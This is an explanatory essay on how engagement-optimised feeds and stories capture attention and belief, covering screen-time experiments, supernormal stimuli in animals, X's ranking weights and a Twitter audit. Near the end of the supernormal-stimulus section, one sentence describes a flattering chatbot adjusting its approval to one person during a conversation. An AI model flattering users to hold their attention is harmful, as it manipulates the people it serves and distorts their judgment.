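# Engagement-optimised narratives, supernormal stimuli and collective reasoning: can AI protect people from capture?

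## What does it mean to be captured by an engagement-optimised narrative?

An engagement-optimised narrative is a story or framing of events that spreads because someone wrote it, or software selected or ranked it, to raise engagement. Engagement is recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies, shares and return visits. A narrative connects events by giving them causes, people to blame or admire, and something at stake. For example, "The council closed the swimming pool" is a bare fact, while "The council is running down the pool so that a developer can have the land" is a narrative, which may be true or false. A person is captured when their attention or beliefs follow whatever grips them and depart from what they would endorse on reflection or from what the evidence supports.

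Newspapers and broadcasters competed for audiences long before the internet, but they made one front page or schedule for everybody and learned slowly and roughly what worked. Online services choose content for each user and record the response within seconds.

### Between an event and a reader

In an invented example, a town closes its swimming pool after an inspector finds a cracked filter. The council posts a notice with a repair date, and a resident posts a one-minute video suggesting that a developer is behind the closure. Either post could now appear in the feed of anyone nearby. A feed is the stream of posts and videos that a service shows a person who opens it.

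A recommender system, the software that picks and orders items for each user, determines whether a given neighbour sees the repair notice or the video. It usually ranks items by predicting what that neighbour will do with each one and combining the predictions into a score. Few people reply to repair notices, so the notice scores low. The video draws angry comments, so it scores high, and its maker sees the numbers and makes a second one. The developer story can crowd out the notice even if nobody involved lies or prefers that story.

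A feed mostly affects which events and framings a person runs into, while a chatbot affects the explanation they come away with. When the neighbour asks why the pool closed, a language model composes an answer from patterns it learned in training and often from web pages it retrieves at that moment. If most of those pages repeat the developer story, the answer may repeat it too. The AI summaries at the top of search results work in much the same way. According to CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, older search engines give readers a list of sources to weigh, while a chatbot gives one direct answer in fluent, confident prose, which can make people less willing to check.

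Advertising explains much of companies' interest in engagement. A free service sells its users' attention to advertisers, and every extra minute of use creates more ad space to sell. Engagement is also easy to measure. A service can record it immediately for every item and every user, at almost no cost, so engineers can show two versions of a feature to two random groups and keep the version that people use more. To find out whether people were glad they watched, the service has to ask them, and most will not answer.

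Most American adults now get some of their news from these channels. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 adults in August 2026, 59% said they get news from social media at least sometimes, up from 53% a year earlier, and 15% said the same of AI chatbots, up from 9% (Atske, 2026, *News Platform Fact Sheet*). Among adults under 30, the social media figure was 75%. Facebook is a regular source of news for 40% of adults, YouTube for 34%, Instagram for 23% and TikTok for 20% (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Social Media and News Fact Sheet*).

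Chatbots are still a minor news source by comparison: only 3% of adults often get news from them, and 1% prefer them to every other source. But the chatbot figure probably understates how much news passes through a language model. Some 70% of adults get news through search at least sometimes, and Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found in February that 60% read AI summaries in search results. (In that earlier survey 13% said they use chatbots for news. Pew worded the question differently, so the step from 13% to 15% is not a trend.)

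### Time, belief and what lasts

People use "capture" for at least three different effects, and each needs its own measurement. Suppose a resident called Dana meets the pool story.

Dana opens the app at 9:00 in the evening, meaning to look for ten minutes. The pool series has reached part fourteen, each part ends on a question, and at 9:50 she is still watching. This is overuse if she would have chosen to watch less with a clear head. To measure it, a researcher needs to know how much time she spent and how much she endorses spending. Her phone logs the time she spent. To find out how much she endorses, the researcher has to ask her or let her set a limit in advance.

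By part fourteen Dana also believes that the council is selling the land. She may be right, so her belief alone doesn't show that she has been captured. Capture depends on whether her belief would have moved just as far if the story had been false. No one can test this on Dana alone, but an experimenter can randomly assign many people to equally gripping accurate and inaccurate stories, then check their beliefs before and after against documents that settle the matter. If the false stories move people's beliefs as far as the true ones, a story's truth makes no difference to whether people believe it.

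This only works for claims that somebody can check. Much of what a narrative conveys, for example that councillors look down on ordinary families, can't be checked against any record, so researchers tend to measure attitudes instead. A common measure is affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Attitudes have no correct value, so a shift in them is evidence of influence but doesn't show whether anyone has been misled.

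The pool reopens in spring with a new filter, months after Dana stopped following the series. If she still distrusts the council over a sale that never happened, or still opens the app at nine every night, the effect has outlasted the exposure. To measure this persistence, an experimenter removes the exposure for a random group, restores normal conditions, and keeps measuring that group alongside one whose exposure never changed. Persistence matters because it turns one wasted evening into many, or a false belief into a lasting grudge, but it is not bad in itself, since anything worth learning also persists.

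The three effects can occur separately. Dana could lose fifty minutes to her feed without believing any of it, while her neighbour could see a single clip and hold the false belief for years. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which suggests that this also happens to real users. Researchers paid some participants to switch off the app's personalisation for four weeks and others to stop using the app altogether. Those who had switched off personalisation used Douyin significantly less afterwards and rated their work or study as more efficient, but opinion polarisation did not change in either group. Evidence that a feed takes up people's time is therefore not enough to show that it changes their minds, though slower effects remain possible because four weeks is a short time for political opinions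 to change.

### Behaviour and endorsed preference

The service's log of Dana's evening shows fifty minutes of strong interest in the pool. When asked the next morning, Dana says she wanted ten. The log records her behaviour but not this endorsed preference, which is what a person says on reflection that they want. A recommender system that learns only from the log will serve her more of the same and succeed by its own measure.

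Dana's morning answer doesn't necessarily represent the real Dana. People give survey answers that make them look good, and they pick up ideas about themselves from the news. Anderson and Wood found that many of the Instagram users they studied overestimate how addicted they are. According to the press summary from Nature Asia (2025), they suggest that loose talk of "addiction" in the media may contribute to this. So a survey in which most people say they use their phones too much proves little. Better evidence comes from people who act on their reflection even when they have to give something up.

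The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song collected evidence of that kind for their working paper *Digital Addiction* (2021, revised 2022). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that logged screen time. They tracked use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They defined addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which use today raises the demand for use tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use more today than they would have chosen in advance. Self-control problems are close to what overuse means here.

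They tested each with a separate randomised treatment. To detect habit, they paid one group $2.50 for every hour by which it cut its use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

To detect self-control problems, they gave another group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override a limit on the spot. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants would give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks, which a person with no self-control problem would have no reason to do.

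The headline estimate goes beyond the effect of either treatment. It comes from a model Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted, in which past use builds up a habit that increases present demand and fades by a constant proportion each period. In that model, a little excess use today increases temptation tomorrow, which leads to more excess use, so permanently removing self-control problems would cut use by more than the limits did in twelve weeks. The estimated reduction is 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use of these apps.

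More than half of those 48 minutes come from the model, which, as Allcott and colleagues acknowledge, assumes a particular shape of demand and of habit decay. They also note that the true figure could be higher, because most of the alternative assumptions they tried raised it, as did reweighting the sample to resemble the American population. However, their surveys walked people through choosing a limit, and a tool buried in a settings menu would surely have less effect. The 22-minute figure is firmer, and 31% is a reasonable best guess for adults in 2020.

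The excess varied widely between people. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put it at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and at more than 100 minutes for 13%. Ignorance was not the main problem. The control group underestimated its future use by only about 4%, and participants predicted quite accurately that cutting down now would make it easier to use less later, but they did very little about it. People who knew that a bonus for cutting down was coming had good reason to start early, yet their early reduction was about an eighth of what the model predicts for people who take this effect into account.

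### What later work found

Short video has grown enormously since 2020, and the one good estimate of excess viewing is larger than the 31% found by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, studied an American platform that sells dramas in one-minute episodes. Viewers buy credit in advance, and the price per unit depends on how much they buy, so their choice shows how much they planned to watch. They watched 23 more episodes than planned, an excess of 82%. The 31% comes to about 45% when restated as a share of what people would have used without self-control problems.

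Bao's explanation is that temptation outlasts the episode. A bout of temptation lasts 6.6 minutes on average in the 2025 version of the paper and 11.2 minutes in the revised abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026). Either way, viewers must decide many times whether to continue while they are still tempted. The estimated excess barely changed between versions, while the estimated length of temptation rose by about 70%, which suggests that the length depends more on the model. These viewers also pay for a service built on cliffhangers, so the 82% figure should not be applied to people scrolling through news.

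The evidence on whether reductions in use last is mixed. The Douyin participants who gave up the app completely for four weeks went back to using it about as much as before, and also reported worse mental health. Their return to the app is hard to reconcile with the lasting reductions among Americans whom researchers had paid to cut down. Perhaps people have to practise using an app less, rather than just wait out a ban, for the habit to weaken, but neither experiment tested that.

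### Ordinary enjoyment and ordinary persuasion

People can spend longer on something than they planned without being captured by it, as when someone reads a novel until two in the morning and would gladly do it again. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish enjoyment from capture by asking what people would choose in advance. Some features make people want to allow themselves more time in future, and others make them want to restrict it. Both kinds increase time on the app, so engagement data alone cannot distinguish them.

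People can also overuse social media and still benefit from it overall. By the brief's estimate, self-control problems on social media cost American users about $20 billion a year, while a single platform provides them with benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. But some people stay on a platform only because everyone else is there, and they may wish it didn't exist even if they have perfect self-control. The brief cites work by Bursztyn and colleagues in which social media looks beneficial when users judge it in isolation, but harmful once the researchers include the harm to people who stay off it.

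Persuasion is harder to distinguish from capture. Advocates have always used vivid cases and villains, and a gripping story can be the quickest way to a true belief. If Dana changes her mind about the council because she sees the minutes of a meeting, and would change it back if the minutes proved to be forged, that is ordinary persuasion. The less the forgery would change her view, the closer she is to capture. Most real cases fall somewhere in between, so capture should be measured as a matter of degree.

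Asking what a person endorses on reflection is a weak test of whether their beliefs have been captured. After fourteen episodes, Dana may reflect at length and still fully endorse the developer story, because the series has supplied most of the material she is reflecting on. The definition of capture therefore also refers to the evidence. The same problem arises when people are asked how they want to spend their time, which is a reason to ask them before the evening starts. The screen-time limits did this by taking effect only the next day.

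## What is a supernormal stimulus, and can a story or a feed be one?

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated or artificial cue that draws a stronger response than the natural cue the response evolved for. In the textbook case, a bird leaves its own eggs to sit on a giant plaster one. This idea from the study of animal behaviour may help explain why some stories hold people longer than they would endorse. If stories can affect people in a similar way, ranking them by engagement could turn up such cues without anyone looking for them.

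### Eggs, beaks and a red stick

The idea goes back to the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), he argued that instinctive behaviour depends on a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, and that animals ignore the rest. A male stickleback, a small fish that turns red underneath in spring, attacks a crude model with a red belly and largely ignores a realistic one without the red. A hen runs to the distress call of a chick she can't see but ignores a chick struggling silently under a glass dome. The effects of several sign stimuli add up, so a strong one can make up for a weak one.

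An animal that relies on so few features may respond more strongly to an object that has more of them than the real thing does. Tinbergen found that oystercatchers, which usually lay three eggs, preferred a clutch of five and would try to brood eggs much too big for them. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) lists similar preferences for particular egg sizes and colours in herring gulls, greylag geese and pied flycatchers.

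The most famous experiment used herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill to make the parent bring up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered. The chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looked nothing like a gull.

Tinbergen and Perdeck never tested the difference statistically. Ross-Smith did so in a related species, the lesser black-backed gull. Chicks pecked 20.91 times in 30 seconds at the rod and 10.41 times at a card model of an adult's head. Ross-Smith also added the rod's features to the model head one at a time. White stripes raised the rate to 17.09 and extra red raised it to 13.94, while length and thinness made almost no difference. The four gains add up to 10.95 pecks, close to the difference of 10.50 between the rod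 and the plain head.

In a companion test, however, the advantage almost disappeared. Chicks pecked 21.95 times at the rod and 20.09 times at the plain head. Most of the other models in that test had at least three of the rod's features, and Ross-Smith suggests that they raised the chicks' general level of pecking. Exaggeration also had a limit. Chicks pecked about 18.6 times at rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick, but only 15.7 times at a 12-millimetre rod.

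In Tinbergen's original data on the colour of the bill spot, chicks pecked more at a model with a black spot than at one with a red spot. He later blamed his procedure, because he had shown the red model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. He then wrote accounts describing an experiment with equal showings that he had never carried out. Machteld (2013), a biologist who did a doctorate under Carel ten Cate at Leiden, recalls on a blog that ten Cate noticed the discrepancies in data sheets Tinbergen had left behind. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) ran the experiment both ways with replicas of the old models. Red got the most pecks when every model was shown equally often, but not when red was shown more often than the other colours, because the chicks lost interest in the model they saw most. This confirmed Tinbergen's guess, which his own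 data had not shown.

### Why a response can overshoot

Suppose a chick's nervous system follows a simple rule, which is to peck harder at redder objects with sharper contrast. Every bill in the nest falls within a narrow range of redness, and the rule works well within that range. A chick with a more exact rule, which made it peck less at anything redder than a real bill, would get no more food than its siblings, so natural selection would not favour it. The chick's response to redder objects is therefore an accident, which becomes visible only when an experimenter presents one.

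Ross-Smith offers a rival explanation for the gulls. Worms and small fish can be thin, reddish and ringed like the rod, so chicks may hatch ready to peck at food that looks like this. Her chicks did choose food items that shared the rod's features, although she could not rule out coincidence. If she is right, the rod exaggerates a worm, and Tinbergen misidentified the natural cue.

Learning can also produce an overshoot, which psychologists call peak shift. In 1959 the psychologist Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. He then taught some of them that a slightly longer wavelength, such as 560, brought no food. When he tested these pigeons across the spectrum, they pecked most at around 540, a colour for which they had never been rewarded.

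*Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* sets out the usual explanation, which is that training creates two overlapping bell curves, one of attraction around the rewarded colour and one of avoidance around the other. The response is attraction minus avoidance. In the invented figures below, attraction peaks at 100 and avoidance at 60, and both curves have a standard deviation of 20 nanometres.

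| Wavelength (nm) | Attraction | Avoidance | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 (unrewarded) | 88 | 60 | 28 |
| 550 (rewarded) | 100 | 53 | 47 |
| 540 | 88 | 36 | 52 |
| 520 | 32 | 8 | 24 |

Moving from 550 to 540 reduces attraction by 12 points but avoidance by 17, so the net response rises. By 520 most of the attraction is gone. The subtraction explains the peak's position but not its height. Hanson's pigeons pecked more at their new peak than pigeons trained only on the rewarded colour, whereas subtraction alone predicts less pecking.

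How far a response overshoots depends on how the stimulus changes. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans and found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. When a change only rearranges the stimulation, as a change of hue does, the response is strongest near a familiar stimulus. When a change makes the stimulation more intense, as when a sound gets louder, the response often keeps rising, and some unfamiliar stimuli draw a much stronger response than any familiar one.

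Ghirlanda and Enquist note in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that most modifications of a familiar stimulus weaken the response. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, describe the preference in peak shift as "directional, but limited". Finding a supernormal stimulus therefore requires a search.

### Searching by computer

Supernormal stimuli can evolve. Some biologists think a cuckoo chick's large, colourful gape and intense begging call stimulate its foster parents more than their own young do, though others dispute this. A computer can search for such stimuli much faster than evolution can if it has a model that predicts the response.

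In 2019 the neuroscientists Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used an artificial neural network to predict how cells in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, would respond to any picture. They then generated pictures to maximise the predicted response and showed them to macaques. Many of the recorded sites in V4 responded more strongly to these pictures than to natural images.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied a similar method to a model of the human brain. TRIBE v2, which Meta developed, predicts the activity that a brain scanner would record while a person watches a video. Bladon and Bent adjusted an image to raise the predicted activity in the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects. At each of 3,000 steps, the computer worked out which small changes to the image would raise that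 activity and made them. They subtracted the average activity predicted for the rest of the cortex, so that an image couldn't score well just by raising activity everywhere.

The resulting image had recognisable eyes, nose and mouth, and it scored 0.339 on the model's scale, about four times the 0.080 scored by a photograph of a face. A line drawing scored 0.039. The comparison uses only one photograph and, more importantly, the scores are the model's predictions. Nobody showed the image to a person in a scanner. A search for images with high predictions also selects for the model's errors, and Bladon and Bent found signs of this. A colour version scored about the same, 0.343, partly by adding fine texture that raised the prediction without making the image more like a face.

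The macaque result is much better evidence because electrodes recorded the response. But neither experiment measured whether anyone wanted to keep looking, and a V4 cell can fire very fast at a picture the animal finds dull.

### Barrett's extension to human life

Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, brought the idea to a wide audience in her 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli*. She argues that human instincts for food, sex and defending territory evolved in a world of scarcity, and that people, unlike gulls, make their own exaggerated cues. Writing in *The Scientist*, she lists "diatribes about menacing enemies" alongside sugary drinks, French fries and huge-eyed stuffed animals. She blames such cues for much of modern obesity, the pull of television and the extreme violence of the past century's wars.

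Sugary drinks fit the definition well. Sweetness is a known cue, ripe fruit sets its natural range, and a factory can exceed that range while removing most of the nutrition that made sweetness worth pursuing. Diatribes are harder to fit, because menace has no obvious unit or agreed natural range, and a frightening speech may describe an enemy who really is dangerous. Daniel Akst, reviewing Barrett in the *Wall Street Journal*, objected instead that she did not weigh the costs of supernormal stimuli against their often substantial benefits.

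Some of the evidence in people comes from art. In 2006, Costa and Corazza compared 776 artistic portraits with matched photographs and found larger, rounder eyes and lips in the portraits. This shows what artists choose to make, which is weaker evidence than measuring how viewers respond. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* uses peak shift to explain the appeal of a Nixon caricature. It gives the example of a rat that learns to choose rectangles over squares and then prefers an even longer rectangle. The rat is hypothetical, and peak shift normally requires two very similar training stimuli, but a square and a rectangle can look quite different.

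### What would make a story supernormal?

The pool story from the previous section contains several cues that a storyteller could exaggerate, most obviously threat. A missed danger can do more harm than a false alarm, so people have good reason to pay attention when someone says that a developer is after the town's land, and the narrator can easily raise the threat from one pool to every park. Outrage at a cheating councillor works in much the same way. The feed around the story adds novelty, by showing something new every few seconds, and approval, by counting likes, which can outnumber the town's residents.

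Peak shift suggests a prediction about group loyalty. Someone who has learned to tell two similar local factions apart should respond most warmly to a figure slightly more partisan than any real member of their own side, because that figure is further from the other side. If Ghirlanda and Enquist's distinction applies here, this preference should be strongest for figures who closely resemble familiar people, while the response to like counts or novelty could keep rising as the counts grow or the novelty comes faster. Both predictions are guesses, since none of the gull, pigeon or brain-model experiments used a story.

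A story may spread because it is useful, well told or true, or because the software showed it to more people, so its popularity doesn't show that it is supernormal. It would be circular to call a story supernormal because it spread, and then say it spread because it is supernormal. A researcher has to name the cue in advance and find its ordinary range, for example by rating how angry residents sound when they discuss the council face to face.

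The researcher could then write several versions of the pool story with the same facts and length, ranging from mild irritation to far more anger than anyone in town expresses. Each version would go to a random group of residents. If viewing time rises through the ordinary range and then falls, the peak marks a good level of anger for a story. If it keeps rising well beyond that range, the anger is acting as a supernormal stimulus, like the stripes on the rod.

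The researcher would also need to check what viewers gained from watching. The rod is a supernormal stimulus partly because pecking at it brings no food. Similarly, the researcher would need to find out whether viewers of the angriest version know more about why the pool closed and when it will reopen, and whether they are glad they watched it. If attention rises with anger while knowledge and satisfaction stay flat or fall, there is a reason to call the angriest version supernormal rather than just popular.

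Records from an ordinary feed can't replace this experiment. The service shows successful items more often, which adds to their total views but can also make viewers tire of them, as happened with Tinbergen's red model. The records could therefore overstate or understate an item's appeal, so the experiment needs to show each version equally often.

### Learning, boredom and scepticism

Tinbergen would have objected to the idea of a supernormal story, because he held that only innate behaviour depends on sign stimuli. He thought that many, perhaps all, learned reactions depend on a quite different kind of situation, and following a story about a council takes language and a great deal of learning. Later evidence has weakened his objection, because Ghirlanda and Enquist found much the same patterns of response in learned and inherited behaviour. But the experiments they reviewed dealt mainly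 with simple things such as lights and sounds, which are far less complex than a plot.

People also learn differently than pigeons do. Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, explain that peak shift is hard to find in humans because people tend to work out an explicit rule, such as "this category is bluer", and apply it most confidently to the most extreme examples. In their experiments, participants learned to sort patterns of coloured circles by hue and size. Participants who could apply their rule throughout the test did best at the extremes, while those whose rule was easy to apply on only half the trials showed a peak shift.

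In a feed, this finding means that a viewer who follows a rule such as "the angrier the post, the more it matters" has no level of anger beyond which their response weakens, and may respond most to the most extreme post. But someone can explain to that viewer why the rule is wrong, which isn't possible with a pigeon. Earlier studies found peak shift in people when they had to respond quickly, when the material was complex or when different kinds of material alternated. Scrolling through a feed is more like those conditions than like a calm sorting task, though the people who sorted circles had no political stake in the outcome.

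Boredom is a more serious problem for the idea of a supernormal story. The gull chicks lost interest within one series of trials, and a viewer who has seen the same villain fourteen times may well do the same. A feed avoids this by replacing whatever has gone stale, like an experimenter switching between model heads, and mass-produced AI content makes replacements much cheaper. So a feed is better described as a search for supernormal stimuli than as one itself, and its success depends on whether such stimuli exist among the items it can choose from. A flattering chatbot comes closer to being a single stimulus, because it can adjust its approval to one person during a conversation.

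Scepticism also limits exaggeration. In a 2001 model of cuckoos and their hosts, Holen and colleagues showed that a parasite's signal has to stay below a certain strength, because beyond it the host can use the exaggeration to recognise the intruder. Readers who have learned to distrust headlines in capital letters do something similar. This defence works much better against crude exaggeration than against a story only slightly more gripping than the truth.

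A cue that reliably attracts attention may not produce belief. Tinbergen described a wasp that hunts honeybees and will hover in front of almost any moving object of the right size, including a stone on a thread, but pounces only if the object smells of bee. Each step in the hunt needs its own cue. The gull chicks may have been making a similar distinction. In an experiment that Ross-Smith cites, chicks called out to models that looked like real heads but stayed almost silent in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. The researchers concluded that the chicks took the rods for food, so vigorous pecking did not show that a chick had mistaken a rod for its parent.

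## How does a recommender system learn what holds attention?

A recommender system learns from records of what people did. Each time the service shows someone a post, it logs whether that person liked it, replied, shared it, hid it or scrolled past. Engineers train a model on these logs to predict how each person will react to posts they haven't seen yet. People's reactions to the posts the model ranks highly then become new training data.

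A recommender system learns which features of posts predict a reaction, so its designers don't have to specify that anger or novelty attracts attention. Some of those features, perhaps including supernormal stimuli, exploit what a psychologist would call a bias. *Pay Attention* (Michel and Gandon, 2024) stresses that the system never identifies the bias as such.

### From thousands of posts to thirty-five

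X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest system to examine because, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), it is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code. On 13 August 2026 it added the weights it uses for ranking, Antipov reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The release still lacks the trained model's live parameters, according to an anonymous guide, *What's missing* (2026), so outsiders can read the formula but can't reproduce what a particular user sees.

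*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's walk-through of the August code, follows a single request. When Dana opens her feed, the software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts, a step called retrieval. One source supplies recent posts from accounts she follows. Another finds posts by strangers, matched to her recent behaviour and a longer-term profile the model has learned. The ranking model then predicts about sixty things Dana might do with each candidate, such as liking it, replying, copying its link or reporting it. A formula combines these predictions into a score. The 50 highest-scoring posts go through visibility checks, and 35 reach her screen.

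The core of the formula is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of action 1 × its probability) + (weight of action 2 × its probability) + …

The model estimates the probability that a viewer will take each action on a post, and people at X choose the weight for each action. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link. Clicking "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, and reporting the post has a weight of −234.

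Suppose any of three posts about the closed swimming pool could appear at the top of Dana's feed. The percentages below are invented. The 2026 score uses the four actions shown. The last column applies Twitter's 2023 weights, including 13.5 for a reply, to likes and replies alone.

| Post | Like | Reply | Copy link | "Not interested" | 2026 score | 2023 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council's repair notice | 2% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.02% | 0.071 | 0.037 |
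| Video blaming a developer | 6% | 5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.274 | 0.705 |
| Swimming club's list of open pools | 8% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.05% | 0.348 | 0.121 |

For the video, the 2026 sum is 0.5 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.004 − 43.2 × 0.002, or 0.274. The list of open pools wins with these weights because Dana might well send it to a friend, but the video wins by a wide margin with the 2023 weights because she might well argue with it. The predictions about Dana are the same in both columns, so the winner depends on which reactions the company has decided to reward.

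These weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's actions. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post already has, so people misread the weights after the release when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions also need large weights to have much effect on the score. A 1% chance that Dana copies the link adds 0.2, as much as a 40% chance that she likes the post.

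X then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts Dana doesn't follow by 0.75 and reduces the score of each further post by the same author. If she follows the maker of the video but not the swimming club, the score of the club's list drops to 0.261 and the video moves into first place.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Twitter first published its engagement formula in March 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the updated weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the tweet's author engages with. The formula strongly favoured tweets likely to start conversations, including arguments.

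The 2023 formula apparently ignored how long people pause over a tweet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed this because people can't help slowing down for trashy content they would never share. The 2026 formula, however, adds 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing time. If the seconds enter the sum unscaled, one minute adds 0.24, nearly as much as the video's entire score in the table. The real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

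The way the model represents posts has changed too. In *X algorithm*, an earlier 2026 description of the code, xAI says it removed every "hand-engineered feature", meaning the signals that programmers used to pick out. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, now learns from users' histories which patterns matter. People still set the weights, but it is now harder for anyone, including X's engineers, to tell which quality of a post led to a high prediction.

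### Two selves and one log

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of what goes wrong when a company relies on a log of its users' behaviour to judge what they want. To show that the problem doesn't depend on greed, they assume the company only wants to make its users happy.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how the impulsive self will behave once the session starts. The researchers count the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

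A feed can gain engagement while becoming less valuable to its user. In a simplified example, Dana uses feed A and goes on to another after each item with probability 0.9, so she sees 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 items on average. Each is worth 1 to her after subtracting the value of what she could have done with the time, so a session is worth 10. Engineers then test feed B, where the probability is 0.975. She now sees 1/(1 − 0.975) = 40 items, with an average net value of 0.1, so a session is worth 4. Dana still opens feed B because 4 is better than nothing. The test shows that engagement has quadrupled, although a session is worth 60% less to her.

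The full model explains how the average can fall so far, by dividing a session into two phases. In the first, the reflective self still wants to be there. After each item it wants another with probability *q*, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. In the second phase it has had enough, but the impulsive self carries on after each item with probability *p*, which adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items. If *v* is the average value of an item in the first phase and *W* is the value of the time it takes, then:

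items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Items in the second phase have no value to Dana but still take up her time. If *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, feed B's figures could come from 22 items she wanted, each with a net value of 1, and 18 she didn't, each with a net value of −1.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content, as with potato chips. Suppose engineers start from feed A, with *q* at 0.9, and raise only the moreishness:

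| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Value to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.92 a session would be worth −1.5, so the reflective self stops opening the app. The company sees engagement climb steadily until one of its heaviest users suddenly quits. In this version of the model, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

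Engagement can also rise because the feed has improved. If the engineers leave moreishness at zero and raise *q* to about 0.929, so that the feed stays interesting for longer, Dana again sees 14 items, but the session is now worth 14 to her instead of 6. A company that only measures session length can't tell these two cases apart. In many real feeds, moreish items are probably more enjoyable too. When Kleinberg and colleagues let moreishness and enjoyment rise together, with enjoyment rising fast enough, engagement was a good guide to value up to a point, after which it became a bad one.

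The model assumes that people can predict fairly well what a session will be worth to them. The screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues gives this some support, though predicting time is easier than predicting satisfaction. The sudden exit is less realistic, because most people probably visit less often before they give up an app, and the company would notice the problem earlier than in the model.

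### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) tested whether a real feed serves people what they say they want. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Because the second list already reflects whom people chose to follow, the comparison shows what the ranking adds to that choice.

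The tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how much the chronological tweets differ from one another. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. They also felt angrier and a little happier, though the researchers had expected only the increase in happiness.

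Overall, people wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. Tests inside Twitter had already shown that the engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the service. Measuring only time spent would therefore have missed people's preference for chronological political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ones Twitter's ranking chose. But almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and people's feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from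 those under the engagement ranking.

Milli and colleagues got better results when they broke ties in preference by choosing the less hostile tweets. This greatly reduced hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side. Both lists drew on a pool of only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil posts by opponents that people would welcome.

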